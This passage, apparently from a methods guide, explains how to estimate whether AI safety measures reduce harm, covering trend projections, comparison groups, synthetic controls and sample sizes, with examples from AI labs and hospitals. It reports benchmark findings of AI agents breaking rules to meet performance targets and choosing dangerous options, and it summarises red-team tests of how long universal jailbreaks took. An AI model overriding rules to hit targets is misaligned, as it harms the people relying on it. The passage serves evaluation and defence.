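The last two rows differ by a factor of more than two, although the curves behind them differ by less than 0.4 points in every month from January to June. In real data, ordinary noise would hide a difference that small. The curves separate only after the launch, reaching a gap of 5 points by December, but by then the evaluator can no longer observe what would have happened without the measure.

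An evaluator who picks the curve after seeing the July to December data therefore has the same freedom as one who picks the baseline months afterwards. The percentage curve makes the measure look more effective, and an evaluator can reasonably defend it because rates can't be negative. A critic could choose the straight line, which makes the measure look almost useless, and point out that it fits the earlier months exactly.

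An evaluator who has seen the data can also choose the shape of the effect to test for. Lopez Bernal and colleagues illustrate six shapes, including a sudden drop, a gradual one, a delayed one and a temporary one. If an evaluator tried all six on a measure with no effect, and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level 26% of the time. The tests overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend that evaluators choose the shape beforehand, from what they know about how the intervention works. A filter that blocks replies should have an effect the day it starts running, whereas a warning to users might take weeks to change what they type.

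A developer that didn't choose a trend curve in advance can still select one using only data from before the launch. With two years of history, an evaluator could fit each candidate curve to the first eighteen months and check which best predicts the next six. Wilder and Zhou observe that machine-learning researchers already know how to handle such prediction problems. If two curves predict equally well, the evaluator should publish both estimates. For the invented series, that would mean reporting a reduction of between 6% and 13%, before accounting for random error.

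### Searching for the date of the change

Sometimes nobody outside a company knows when it introduced a measure, as with the change that apparently ended Waymo's school-bus citations. An outsider could try every month as the break date and keep the one with the largest change. A significance test has to allow for that search, just as it does for a search for a baseline.

The economist Donald Andrews published the standard solution in 1993. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

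1. Leave out the first and last 15% of the series, where one side of the break would have too few points.
2. For each remaining date, estimate the change, divide it by its standard error and square the result.
3. Keep the largest of these values and compare it with a threshold that accounts for the search.

The 5% threshold for detecting a break is 3.84 when the date is fixed in advance. When the date is found by searching the middle 70% of the series and only one coefficient can change, the threshold is about 8.7, so the change must be about 2.9 times its standard error instead of 1.96 times. An evaluator who searched for the date but used 3.84 would find a break in roughly one in three series that have none.

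If the release notes give the launch date, the ordinary threshold is correct for that date. Searching for the clearest break can still be a useful check, much like testing placebo dates. If the clearest break came in April and the measure arrived in July, something else probably caused most of the fall. But Andrews calculated his thresholds for long series, so they are unreliable with twelve monthly figures. A significant break shows that something changed around that date, but the change could as easily have been in the grader as in the model.

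### Why safety scores move without the measure

An evaluator needs to know what was driving a trend to judge whether it would have continued. Scores may have been improving because models were becoming more capable, and more capable models do better on the test. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this across dozens of language models. They combined each model's results on capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a single score and ranked the models by it. They then calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking on each safety test, where +100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse.

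| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

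For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. If a developer reports a better TruthfulQA score after adding a safety measure, the improvement may therefore only reflect that its new model is more capable. On the sycophancy test, by contrast, the more capable models scored worse, so a measure that kept the score level through an upgrade could have had a large effect.

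An evaluator can adjust for rising capability by including it in the regression. Suppose that, among earlier models, 10 extra points of capability went with 4 fewer failures per 100 prompts. If a new model scores 15 points higher and has 8 fewer failures per 100 prompts, capability accounts for 6 of the 8, and everything else, including the safety measure, accounts for the other 2. This can overcorrect if the safety training itself raised the capability score. It also relies on differences between models to predict what happens when one company improves its own.

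Later research suggests that applying the same correction in every case would be unwise. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents take dangerous options, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that computer-using agents that followed instructions better were generally safer, especially among proprietary models. That comparison left out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so it doesn't cover everything a weaker agent does.

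Even on one test, the correlation with capability can depend on which score is used. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and labels them safe or unsafe. Average accuracy on the two kinds of record correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16. That second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, also disappeared when they had tested eighteen. An evaluator who estimates a capability trend from a company's last half-dozen releases could easily be fitting noise.

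Successive releases don't follow a steady trend either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target, compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only two of the nine changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT between versions 5.1 and 5.5. If a developer had added a monitor alongside an upgrade like either of these and seen no change in harm, the monitor might have prevented a large rise.

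*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports a similar setback for Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight models, possibly because it was the first in the family that could process images. But the study compared only four generations, too few to tell a real dip and recovery from noise.

Companies also change their training repeatedly, which creates a difficulty that better statistics can't remove. Suppose the fall of 3 a month in the invented series came from a small training fix every month. Each fix would have zero effect when measured against the trend, because the trend already includes the improvement expected from the next fix. But the rate wouldn't have fallen without the fixes.

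The right projection depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If the July measure was added to the usual monthly fix, its effect is −2. If it replaced that fix, the July rate would have stayed at 45 without it, and the effect is −5. To measure the value of the whole programme, a developer should compare the updated model with one that received none of the fixes. The monthly rates alone don't show which case applies, but the release notes might.

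### Safeguards that harden after attacks

Defences against jailbreaks are a special case, because developers strengthen them in response to attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested these defences for two years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests, here about biological misuse. They needed ten minutes and a publicly known attack for the earlier system, but more than seven hours and a new attack for the later one, about 40 times as much expert effort.

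AISI credits the fortyfold gain in jailbreak resistance to extra layers of defence, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It found little sign that capability was responsible. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Xander Davies of AISI describes the relationship as positive but small next to the fortyfold gain. For jailbreak resistance, the capability trend is therefore a smaller concern for an evaluator than the other defences a company added at the same time.

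The fortyfold figure is good evidence that some safeguards improved, but a poor basis for a projection. It compares only two systems, which is too few to show whether progress was steady, and AISI doesn't name them. If different companies made them, part of the gap may come from differences between the companies rather than progress over time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on these tests, Davies (2025) reports that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. He also reports that breaking a single model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests, so the trend in one category is almost no guide to the trend in others.

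The testers' skills also change between measurements. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. If the testers had become twice as fast over those six months, the same defences would have taken 14 hours to break with their old skills, and the true gain would be eightyfold. To separate changes in the defences from changes in the testers' skills, testers could repeat the old attacks on the new system and the new attacks on the old one.

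Projections can also fail because the trend speeds up. The *Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI reported that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Suppose the true doubling time had fallen to four months. Over half a year, the old trend would predict growth by a factor of 1.7, but the actual factor would be 2.8. If cyber misuse grew at the same rate, a projection from the old trend would set the counterfactual too low and make a working safeguard look less effective than it was.

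### A sepsis alarm in San Diego

Few published evaluations of deployed AI monitors model the trend around deployment. One of the clearer examples is a hospital study, in which the AI monitors patients rather than a chatbot. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) evaluated COMPOSER, a program that reads patients' records and warns nurses of possible sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health started using it on 7 December 2022. The study covers 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before that date and 1,152 from the 145 days after.

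Boussina and colleagues applied a Bayesian structural time-series model to monthly figures. Like segmented regression, this model projects the pre-launch trend forward, but its slope can drift over time and it adjusts for other variables. In their model, these variables included the season, the number of patients in the department, COVID-19 infection, age and how ill patients were.

| Outcome | Before | Projected without the alarm | Observed after |
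|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Worsening of organ function over 72 hours (score) | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.56 |

In the simple comparison, the death rate fell by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point, so chance could easily explain the fall. Compared with the projection, the death rate was 1.9 points lower, a relative reduction of 17%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 3.5 points. A difference of 1.9 points means about 22 extra survivors in five months. Allowing for the trend and the season makes the measure look better here, unlike in the invented series.

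More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the projected rise from 10.3% to 11.4%. Some rise is plausible, because the follow-up ran from December to April and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. But the earlier period provides little evidence for a seasonal pattern, because it contained only one complete December and two of each month from January to April, all during the pandemic. Patients' age, other illnesses and organ function at the onset of sepsis were similar before and after, so sicker patients don't explain the rise.

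The result for recommended care is more convincing because the projection hardly differs from the earlier average, so the 5-point gain doesn't depend on the projection. The alarm could also plausibly have affected care, since nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients tended to receive antibiotics sooner.

The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. Preparation had also begun about six months before the launch, with teaching sessions for nurses and a silent trial in which doctors reviewed the program's output. If the teaching improved care immediately, the last months of the baseline already contained some of the benefit, and the projection understates the effect of the whole effort. If the teaching helped only after the launch, the estimated effect of the alarm includes the benefit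 of the teaching. Five months is also too short to show whether nurses would keep responding once the alarm was no longer new.

A newer paper on the same system, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, describes a version that uses a language model to read clinical notes. This version detected 72% of sepsis cases, and 53% of its alerts were correct. These figures measure detection rather than survival, so the paper doesn't settle the questions above.

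Boussina and colleagues report that no other quality programme was running at the same time, which removes one rival explanation. They couldn't check whether deaths from sepsis were falling anyway that winter, because every emergency department in their health system had the alarm.

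## Using a comparison group the measure did not reach

A hospital without the sepsis alarm could have shown whether deaths from sepsis were falling anyway that winter. Such a hospital would be a comparison group, which NHTSA also lacked when it assessed Autosteer. For an AI product, the group can consist of users, models, places or harm categories that the safety measure didn't reach. The usual way to use it is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison group's change from the treated group's change:

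effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose the developer in the invented series launched its July measure everywhere except Canada, and counted harmful responses per 10,000 in both places.

| | January to June | July to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with the measure | 52.5 | 32.5 | −20 |
| Canada | 62.5 | 44.5 | −18 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −2 |

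The result is the same as in the interrupted time series analysis, but the evaluator no longer has to guess how the earlier decline would have continued. Anything that lowered the rate equally in both places cancels out, whether or not it is known. Canada's higher rate doesn't affect the result either, because the method compares changes rather than levels.

The method relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the measure. If Y(0) is the rate without the measure, the assumption is:

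treated group's mean change in Y(0) = comparison group's mean change in Y(0)

The evaluator can't check this directly, because nobody observes the treated group's Y(0) after the launch. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the method, explains that the groups may differ in ways that affect which of them gets the measure, as long as those differences add a constant amount to the outcome. The result is therefore not biased if Canadians ask riskier questions all year round, but it would be biased by a new jailbreak that spreads only in Canada in August.

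A comparison group does not automatically remove regression to the mean either. Suppose two countries both have a true rate of 50, but in June one records 60 by chance and the other records 50, so the developer launches a monitor in the first country. If both record 50 in July, the rate has fallen by 10 in the country with the monitor and stayed the same in the other, so a useless monitor appears to have reduced the rate by 10. A fair comparison would use a country that also recorded 60 in June.

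### The harm categories that OpenAI did not target

OpenAI's published figures for its October 2025 update are detailed enough to try the method. They include scores for the 15 August and 3 October models in 13 harm categories. The update targeted four of these categories: mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm intent and self-harm instructions. The other nine, such as extremism and harassment, can serve as the comparison group.

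| Failure rate | August model | October model | Change in points | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine other categories | 19.6% | 14.6% | −5.0 | −26% |
| Self-harm intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | −5.9 | −47% |
| Self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | −8.5 | −44% |

The October model did better on this test, and we can see that without a comparison group because both models were run on it. The comparison group helps show how much of the self-harm improvement came from OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations and how much came from changes that made the model safer in general.

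Failures on self-harm intent fell by 5.9 percentage points and those in the comparison categories by 5.0, which leaves only 0.9 points to attribute to the targeted work. In relative terms, the October failure rate was 0.532 times the August rate for self-harm intent and 0.745 times the August rate for the comparison categories. Dividing 0.532 by 0.745 gives 0.714, a net reduction of 29%.

Subtracting points assumes that the self-harm failure rate would have fallen by 5.0 points without the targeted work, from 12.6% to 7.6%. Dividing assumes that it would have fallen by 26%, to 9.4%. The actual rate of 6.7% is 12% below the first estimate and 29% below the second.

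The scale matters here because the groups started at different levels, so trends that are parallel in points generally aren't parallel in percentages. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that an evaluator can ignore the scale essentially only when one part of the population got the treatment as if at random and, in the rest, the distribution of untreated outcomes didn't change over time. A company that picks which harms to work on while its models keep changing meets neither condition.

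OpenAI's figures fit the ratio slightly better. The three comparison categories with August failure rates below 13% improved by 2.6 points on average, and the other six by 6.2 points, but the relative falls were almost equal, at 27% and 25%. The three low categories also started closest to self-harm intent. With only those three as the comparison group, the net reduction is 3.3 points or 27%, and the two counterfactuals are 10.0% and 9.2%, much closer than before. An evaluator who isn't sure which scale is right can therefore reduce the problem by choosing comparison categories that started at rates similar to the target category's.

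Even the 29% may be too small, because all 13 categories belong to the same model and the update may have improved the comparison categories too, which is called spillover. Suppose 2 of the 5 points of improvement in those categories came from the self-harm training, perhaps because the model became better at noticing that somebody might get hurt. The evaluator should then subtract only 3 points, which makes the effect on self-harm intent 2.9 points instead of 0.9. An evaluator can't measure the spillover from the table, because OpenAI didn't publish scores for a model trained without the sensitive-conversation work.

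Spillover can also make a measure look more effective than it is. Suppose a monitor on a company's chat app prevents 3 harmful replies per 10,000, and the users who prompt another 2 switch to the company's unmonitored coding tool, which has the same amount of traffic. The app's rate falls by 5 and the coding tool's rises by 2, so difference-in-differences gives a reduction of 7, although the monitor prevented only 3.

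OpenAI's table gives no error margins. If each category had 500 prompts (an invented figure), the fall of 5.9 points would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, twice the net effect. The untargeted categories also changed by very different amounts. When self-harm intent and the nine comparison categories are ranked by improvement, self-harm intent comes third in both points and percentages. So the table is weak evidence that the targeted work had an additional effect on self-harm intent. Self-harm instructions show a larger net reduction in points (3.5) but a smaller one as a ratio (24%).

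For mental health and emotional reliance, the net reductions are about 60 and 42 points, too large for the change in any of the nine categories to explain. But OpenAI built those two tests around its existing models' failures, and subtracting another category's change can't correct for that. The table also doesn't represent production traffic, so none of these net figures is an estimate of how much less often users get a harmful reply.

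### When the comparison hospitals improve too

Two English patient-safety programmes show how much a comparison group can change an evaluation's conclusion. The second phase of the Safer Patients Initiative (2007 to 2009) tried to make whole hospitals safer through better leadership, infection control and monitoring of patients. *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* compared nine participating hospitals with nine matched hospitals outside the programme. The evaluators reviewed patients' notes from before and after the programme, surveyed staff, and collected data on infection rates and each hospital's use of soap and hand rub.

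One of the programme's clearest before-and-after gains was in the use of a recommended score for the severity of pneumonia. Participating hospitals used it for 2.0% of the reviewed patients before the programme and 41.7% afterwards, a rise of 39.7 points. In the comparison hospitals, use rose from 1.9% to 21.4%, a rise of 19.5 points, so an increase about half as large occurred without the programme. The remaining 20 points could easily be due to chance, because each group had only 50 to 60 patients in each period. The odds of a patient being scored rose 2.1 times as much in the participating hospitals, but the 99% confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 11.1.

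On other measures, the two groups improved almost equally. Hospitals in both groups used far more soap and hand rub, and infections with *Clostridium difficile* and MRSA, two bacteria that spread in hospitals, fell sharply in both. The funder's own summary, the Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011), reports that the evaluation detected no significant additional effect. The evaluators write that their conclusion could have been different without concurrent controls. That seems an understatement, because falling infections and better monitoring would have looked like a success if they had studied only the participating hospitals.

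For the death rate, the comparison group made the apparent effect larger rather than smaller. Among the medical patients whose notes the evaluators reviewed, the rate fell from 10.3% to 6.1% in participating hospitals and rose from 17.3% to 21.4% in comparison hospitals, a net reduction of 8.3 points (P = 0.043). But reviewers classed fewer than 8% of the deaths as avoidable, so preventing every avoidable death would have lowered a rate of 10.3% by only about 0.8 points. About half of the net reduction comes from the rise in the comparison hospitals, which the programme did not reach. A comparison group can evidently create an apparent effect as well as remove one, especially when it starts from a very different level.

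Matching Michigan was a program begun in 2009 to repeat an American success in preventing bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. More than 200 English intensive care units took part in four groups, which received training at different times. In adult units, the infection rate fell by 60% in 20 months, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

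Units still waiting for training served as the comparison group. Each new group joined with an infection rate close to the one the previous group had reached after training, and the decline didn't speed up once a group had been trained. Infections patients had caught before entering intensive care fell in parallel, although the programme didn't target them. This second check resembles the use of OpenAI's untargeted harm categories. Both checks suggest that most of the 60% fall would have happened without the training. A later paper, *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, cautiously describes the fall as following "interventions and system-wide changes".

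In *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015) describe a "rising tide", in which the public concern that leads somebody to design and test a programme also leads others to work on the same problem. By the time the evaluation starts, the comparison hospitals are improving too. The same could easily happen with AI companies. If a lawsuit over a chatbot leads one company to add a monitor and its rivals to retrain their models, a comparison with the rivals may show no net effect even though the monitor works.

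A comparison group may also improve because it copies the intervention, which evaluators call contamination. Chen and colleagues explain how to tell contamination from a rising tide. The strongest evidence for a rising tide is improvement across the whole system, including places outside the study. The next strongest is improvement in both groups before the intervention began. For example, when a Boston hospital used standard treatment plans to shorten surgical patients' stays, stays at neighbouring hospitals also became shorter. Stays had started to fall at all the hospitals before the plans existed, and the average American hospital stay fell from 9.1 days in 1990 to 7.8 in 1995. In interviews, staff at the comparison hospitals attributed their shorter stays to competition, not the Boston plans.

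In the Safer Patients Initiative, contamination is unlikely because the evaluators recruited the comparison hospitals after the fact, so staff there did not know about the study and could not have reacted to it. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, for which researchers observed units at work, found the recommended practices in wide use on every unit they observed, including two outside the Matching Michigan programme. In 11 of the 17 participating units studied, collecting infection data was the most prominent or only response to the programme. Many units therefore had little left to adopt, and the lack of a net effect is weak evidence about what the practices themselves achieve.

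How much a null result matters depends on the decision being made. An English health official in 2011 could reasonably have concluded that more training of this kind wasn't worth the money, but a hospital in a country where nobody had yet adopted the practices couldn't conclude that from the same data. Likewise, if a company's monitor adds nothing to a model that has just had extensive safety training, another company with an older model might still benefit from the monitor.

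Adjusting for a background trend can reverse the direction of an estimate. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* describes a trial in which the intervention at first seemed to help slightly. But the outcome was also rising in places that hadn't yet started the intervention, and after the researchers adjusted for that rise, the estimate pointed towards harm. The adjusted estimate wasn't statistically significant, so the intervention may still have helped.

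### Combining several comparison groups

Sometimes no single comparison group has the right trend, but a mixture of them does. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of untreated units, with weights that make it follow the treated unit as closely as possible before the launch. In this invented example, a developer launches a measure in one country at the start of July:

| Harmful replies per 10,000 | April | May | June | July |
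|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the measure | 50 | 46 | 42 | 34 |
| Country A | 60 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Country B | 40 | 38 | 36 | 34 |
| Half A and half B | 50 | 46 | 42 | 38 |

From June to July, difference-in-differences gives an effect of −2 with country A as the comparison and −6 with country B. Neither country had a parallel trend, because the treated country's rate had been falling by 4 a month, A's by 6 and B's by 2. The half-and-half mix of A and B matches the treated country's rate exactly in all three earlier months and gives an effect of −4.

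A good match is less convincing when it rests on little earlier data. With three earlier months and twenty candidate countries, a computer can usually find a mix that fits well, partly by matching random noise. The evaluator needs a long history and should run placebo tests, which pretend that each untreated country got the measure and calculate its "effect" in the same way. If the estimated effect in the country that did get the measure isn't unusually large compared with these, it could be due to chance.

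*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses both a before-and-after comparison and a comparison group to evaluate an AI tool that drafts petitions on Change.org. The tool isn't a safety measure, but the company introduced it much as a developer might introduce one. Users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada all had it from 2 October 2023, and users in Australia got it eleven weeks later. The researchers compared those eleven weeks with 65 weeks before the tool existed. They left out the 26 weeks in between, when Change.org was testing the tool on an unknown share of users.

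Median petition length rose by about 54 words more in the three countries than in Australia, an increase of 49% on the earlier median of 110 words. Independent raters also judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive. A developer who measured only the text would have reported a success. But the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to Australia. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, so there is no sign that the tool helped, but it isn't established that it did harm.

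Before using Australia as the comparison, Corpus and colleagues checked that its earlier trends resembled those of the treated countries. New Zealand and India also got the tool late but failed this check, so they were used only in a synthetic control, which gave consistent results. Australia also failed the check for the number of people writing petitions. For that outcome, the researchers used a Bayesian structural time-series model, the same kind as in the sepsis study, and found no clear effect.

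Their choice of baseline still affects the comment result. The fall is 2.5 points when measured against the average of the 65 earlier weeks, but about 5 points in most weeks when measured against the single week before testing began. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* explains that an average over many periods is less noisy but requires the trends to have been parallel for longer. If the gap between two groups drifts by 0.5 a month, comparing the launch month with the month before gives an error of 0.5, while comparing it with the average of the previous six months gives an error of 1.75. The single week in the petition study may have been unusually good, so the average seems the safer baseline there.

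The researchers also followed people who wrote two petitions. Among those who had the tool only for their second, the share of petitions with a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. The researchers link this fall to the tool, but second petitions also did worse among people who never had it, and the fall was steepest among people who had it both times. Much of the fall is therefore probably regression to the mean, which the researchers acknowledge for second petitions in general.

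The main weakness is that the principal analysis has only one comparison country. Thousands of Australian petitions make the weekly figures precise, but they don't protect against an event that affects all of Australia. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, in the second week of the comparison. If the campaign made Australians comment more on petitions, the tool would look worse than it was. The synthetic control offers some protection, but it adds only two countries, and neither had passed the original check.

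### Testing whether the trends were parallel

Passing a check of earlier trends is weaker evidence than it seems. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, examined 12 economics papers that plotted the gap between treated and comparison groups before and after a policy. He calculated how fast the gap would have to drift, at a steady rate, for the usual test to detect it half the time, and how much that drift would distort the estimated effect. In the worst case, the distortion was larger than the reported effect, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

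A simplified version of his argument shows why. Suppose an evaluator has figures for three months, with the launch after the second. A useless measure reaches one group, whose rate was already falling by 4 points a month relative to the comparison group. If each monthly change in the gap has a standard error of 2, then:

1. The earlier change is right at the edge of statistical significance, so the test detects the drift about half the time.
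2. The later change is just as large and just as noisy, so the useless measure has a statistically significant "effect" about half the time.
3. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore raises a false alarm ten times as often as it should.

Keeping only the analyses that pass the test can increase the bias. The test is most likely to miss the earlier decline when the treated group's measured rate happens to be too high in the second month, because the fall from the first month then looks smaller. The second month is also the baseline for the effect, so the same error makes the later fall look larger. In this example, if the monthly errors are independent, the average false effect is 4 points across all analyses and about 4.8 across those that pass. Roth found that keeping only the analyses that passed increased the bias in most of the cases he examined.

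His results cover only a small sample of published papers and mostly assume a steady drift. A test is better at catching a drift that has slowed by the launch, and worse at catching one that is speeding up. Data from more periods before the launch usually helps. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) argues that preliminary tests should have a central role, and develops confidence intervals that account for having passed one. These intervals still depend on the earlier violations being a reasonable guide to the later ones.

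An evaluator can ask how far from parallel the trends would have to be to change the conclusion. The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth published a method for this in 2023. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) describes one version, which assumes that the largest violation of parallel trends between consecutive periods after the launch is at most M times the largest one before it. Setting M = 0 assumes exactly parallel trends after the launch, while M = 1 allows violations as large as the worst one before it.

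Suppose the gap between two countries never moved by more than 2 points from one month to the next before the launch, and the estimated effect is −5 in each of the first two months after it. Ignoring random error, the true effect lies within these ranges:

| M | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 1 | −7 to −3 | −9 to −1 |
| 2 | −9 to −1 | −13 to +3 |

The range is wider in the second month because two monthly violations can add up. The first-month effect could be zero only if M were at least 2.5, so the conclusion holds even under a violation more than twice as large as any in the earlier data. The second-month effect could be zero with an M of only 1.25. An evaluator can report these break-even values and let readers judge whether violations that large are plausible.

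If the gap was already changing steadily, a different version of the method is more suitable. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) explains that this version's starting point, again M = 0, extends the earlier trend in a straight line. Suppose the treated country had been improving by 1 point a month relative to the other. The estimate for the first month then changes from −5 to −4. If the evaluator allows the line to bend by up to half a point, the range is −4.5 to −3.5.

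These bounds can be too narrow when the earlier months were uneventful. Two countries' rates may have moved together for half a year only because nothing happened in either country, and then a jailbreak spreads in one of them just after the launch. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) warns that multiplying a small earlier violation by M can exclude the true later one. The evaluator can instead set a fixed limit, such as 3 points, based on how much past jailbreaks have raised the rate. That limit is also a judgement, and an evaluator who sets it after seeing the results could choose one that still leaves an effect.

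OpenAI's table allows none of these checks, because it covers only two models and shows no earlier trend. The nearest substitute is the spread among the nine comparison categories, whose changes have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The net effect on self-harm intent would disappear if, without the measure, failures there would have fallen just 0.9 points more than in the average comparison category.

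### Choosing the comparison group afterwards

An evaluator who picks the comparison group after seeing the results has as much freedom as one who picks the baseline window. The next table shows the estimated net effect of OpenAI's targeted work on self-harm intent, using each of the nine categories in turn as the only comparison.

| Comparison category | Its failure rate, August to October | Net change in points | Net change as a ratio |
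|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 6.7% to 7.5% | −6.7 | −52% |
| Threatening hate | 22.0% to 20.9% | −4.8 | −44% |
| Personal data | 12.4% to 9.2% | −2.7 | −28% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 21.8% to 16.6% | −0.7 | −30% |
| Non-violent hate | 20.0% to 14.7% | −0.6 | −28% |
| Threatening harassment | 34.7% to 29.4% | −0.6 | −37% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 9.4% to 4.1% | −0.6 | +22% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 28.0% to 20.0% | +2.1 | −26% |
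| Sexual exploitation | 21.5% to 9.0% | +6.6 | +27% |

With extremism as the comparison, the targeted work appears to have halved the failures. But self-harm intent improved less than sexual exploitation of minors, which the work did not target. In two rows, the direction of the effect depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Almost any of these choices is defensible. Extremism has little to do with mental health, so spillover from the targeted work should be small. Sexual exploitation of minors, like self-harm, concerns vulnerable people, and its starting rate was close to that of self-harm intent.

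An evaluator who can average any selection of the nine has 511 possible comparison groups. Measured in points, self-harm intent improved more than about three-quarters of these groups and less than about a quarter. As with baseline windows, those shares aren't probabilities. Compared with Rhode Island alone, Connecticut's crackdown on speeding would have appeared to achieve nothing in 1956.

The best protection is to name the comparison group before the launch, along with the scale and the reason for expecting parallel trends. An evaluator who arrives later can still choose the group using only pre-launch information, such as starting rates, earlier trends and which categories the training data covered. The evaluator should then publish the result for every plausible comparison group and check whether dropping any single member changes the conclusion. OpenAI published a full table rather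 than a single headline percentage, so outsiders can run these checks.

Choosing a comparison group late can also be legitimate, as it was for the comparison hospitals in the Safer Patients Initiative. If deployment logs show that Canada received half of the July measure by mistake, the evaluator should drop Canada or adjust for its partial treatment. The evaluator should then check every other comparison country for the same mistake, as with months that have missing data.

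## Building the comparison into the rollout

Before a launch, a developer can choose a comparison group at random instead of looking for one later among the countries or harm categories that the measure did not cover. In a holdback, the developer randomly chooses which users get the safety measure now and which get it later or not at all. Both groups then use the product during the same weeks. If the decline in the invented series had continued, a holdback group would have averaged 34.5 harmful responses per 10,000 from July to December, and everyone else 32.5. The developer would have measured the effect of −2 per 10,000 without choosing a baseline or working out why the rate was falling.

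Random assignment should usually be by user rather than by conversation. If a chatbot remembers earlier chats, a user who has one conversation with the measure and the next without it carries some of its effect into the second. The evaluator should also count all users in the group they were assigned to, even those who switched the measure off or stopped using the product. Otherwise a monitor that annoys risky users into leaving would appear to make the remaining users safer.

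Randomisation doesn't prevent spillover. If the measure blocks a jailbreak for 95% of users, fewer people may share it online, so its use falls in the holdback group too. The developer also has to maintain two versions of the product, which gets harder with each release.

Companies already run such tests for other purposes. *SAGE* (2026) describes live tests of alternative instructions for a mental-health chatbot, in which versions were promoted according to how many users returned the next day. Safety violations stayed at or below 0.04% of evaluated messages in the promoted versions, "with no systematic regression". This result is more reassuring if many messages were evaluated. An evaluator would need about 118,000 messages per version to have a good chance of noticing a doubling from 0.02% to 0.04%.

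### How many conversations a rare harm requires

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Evaluators often aim for 80%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. For two groups of equal size, the number of conversations needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the failure rate without the measure and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. At 1 failure per 10,000 conversations, p₁ is 0.0001, and a measure that halves the rate makes p₂ 0.00005. The result is about 471,000 conversations per group, in which the evaluator would expect 47 failures without the measure and 24 with it. Smaller effects need far more:

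| Reduction to detect | Conversations per group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 471,000 |
| 30% | 1.5 million |
| 20% | 3.5 million |
| 10% | 14.9 million |

These figures are for independent conversations. If each user has 20 conversations and the correlation between any two of them is 0.05, the number of conversations needed to detect a halving nearly doubles, to about 918,000.

A safety measure's effect is easier to test when the harm is more common. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate its harassment policy before other safeguards acted. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 84,000 turns per group.

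### Oversampling flagged conversations

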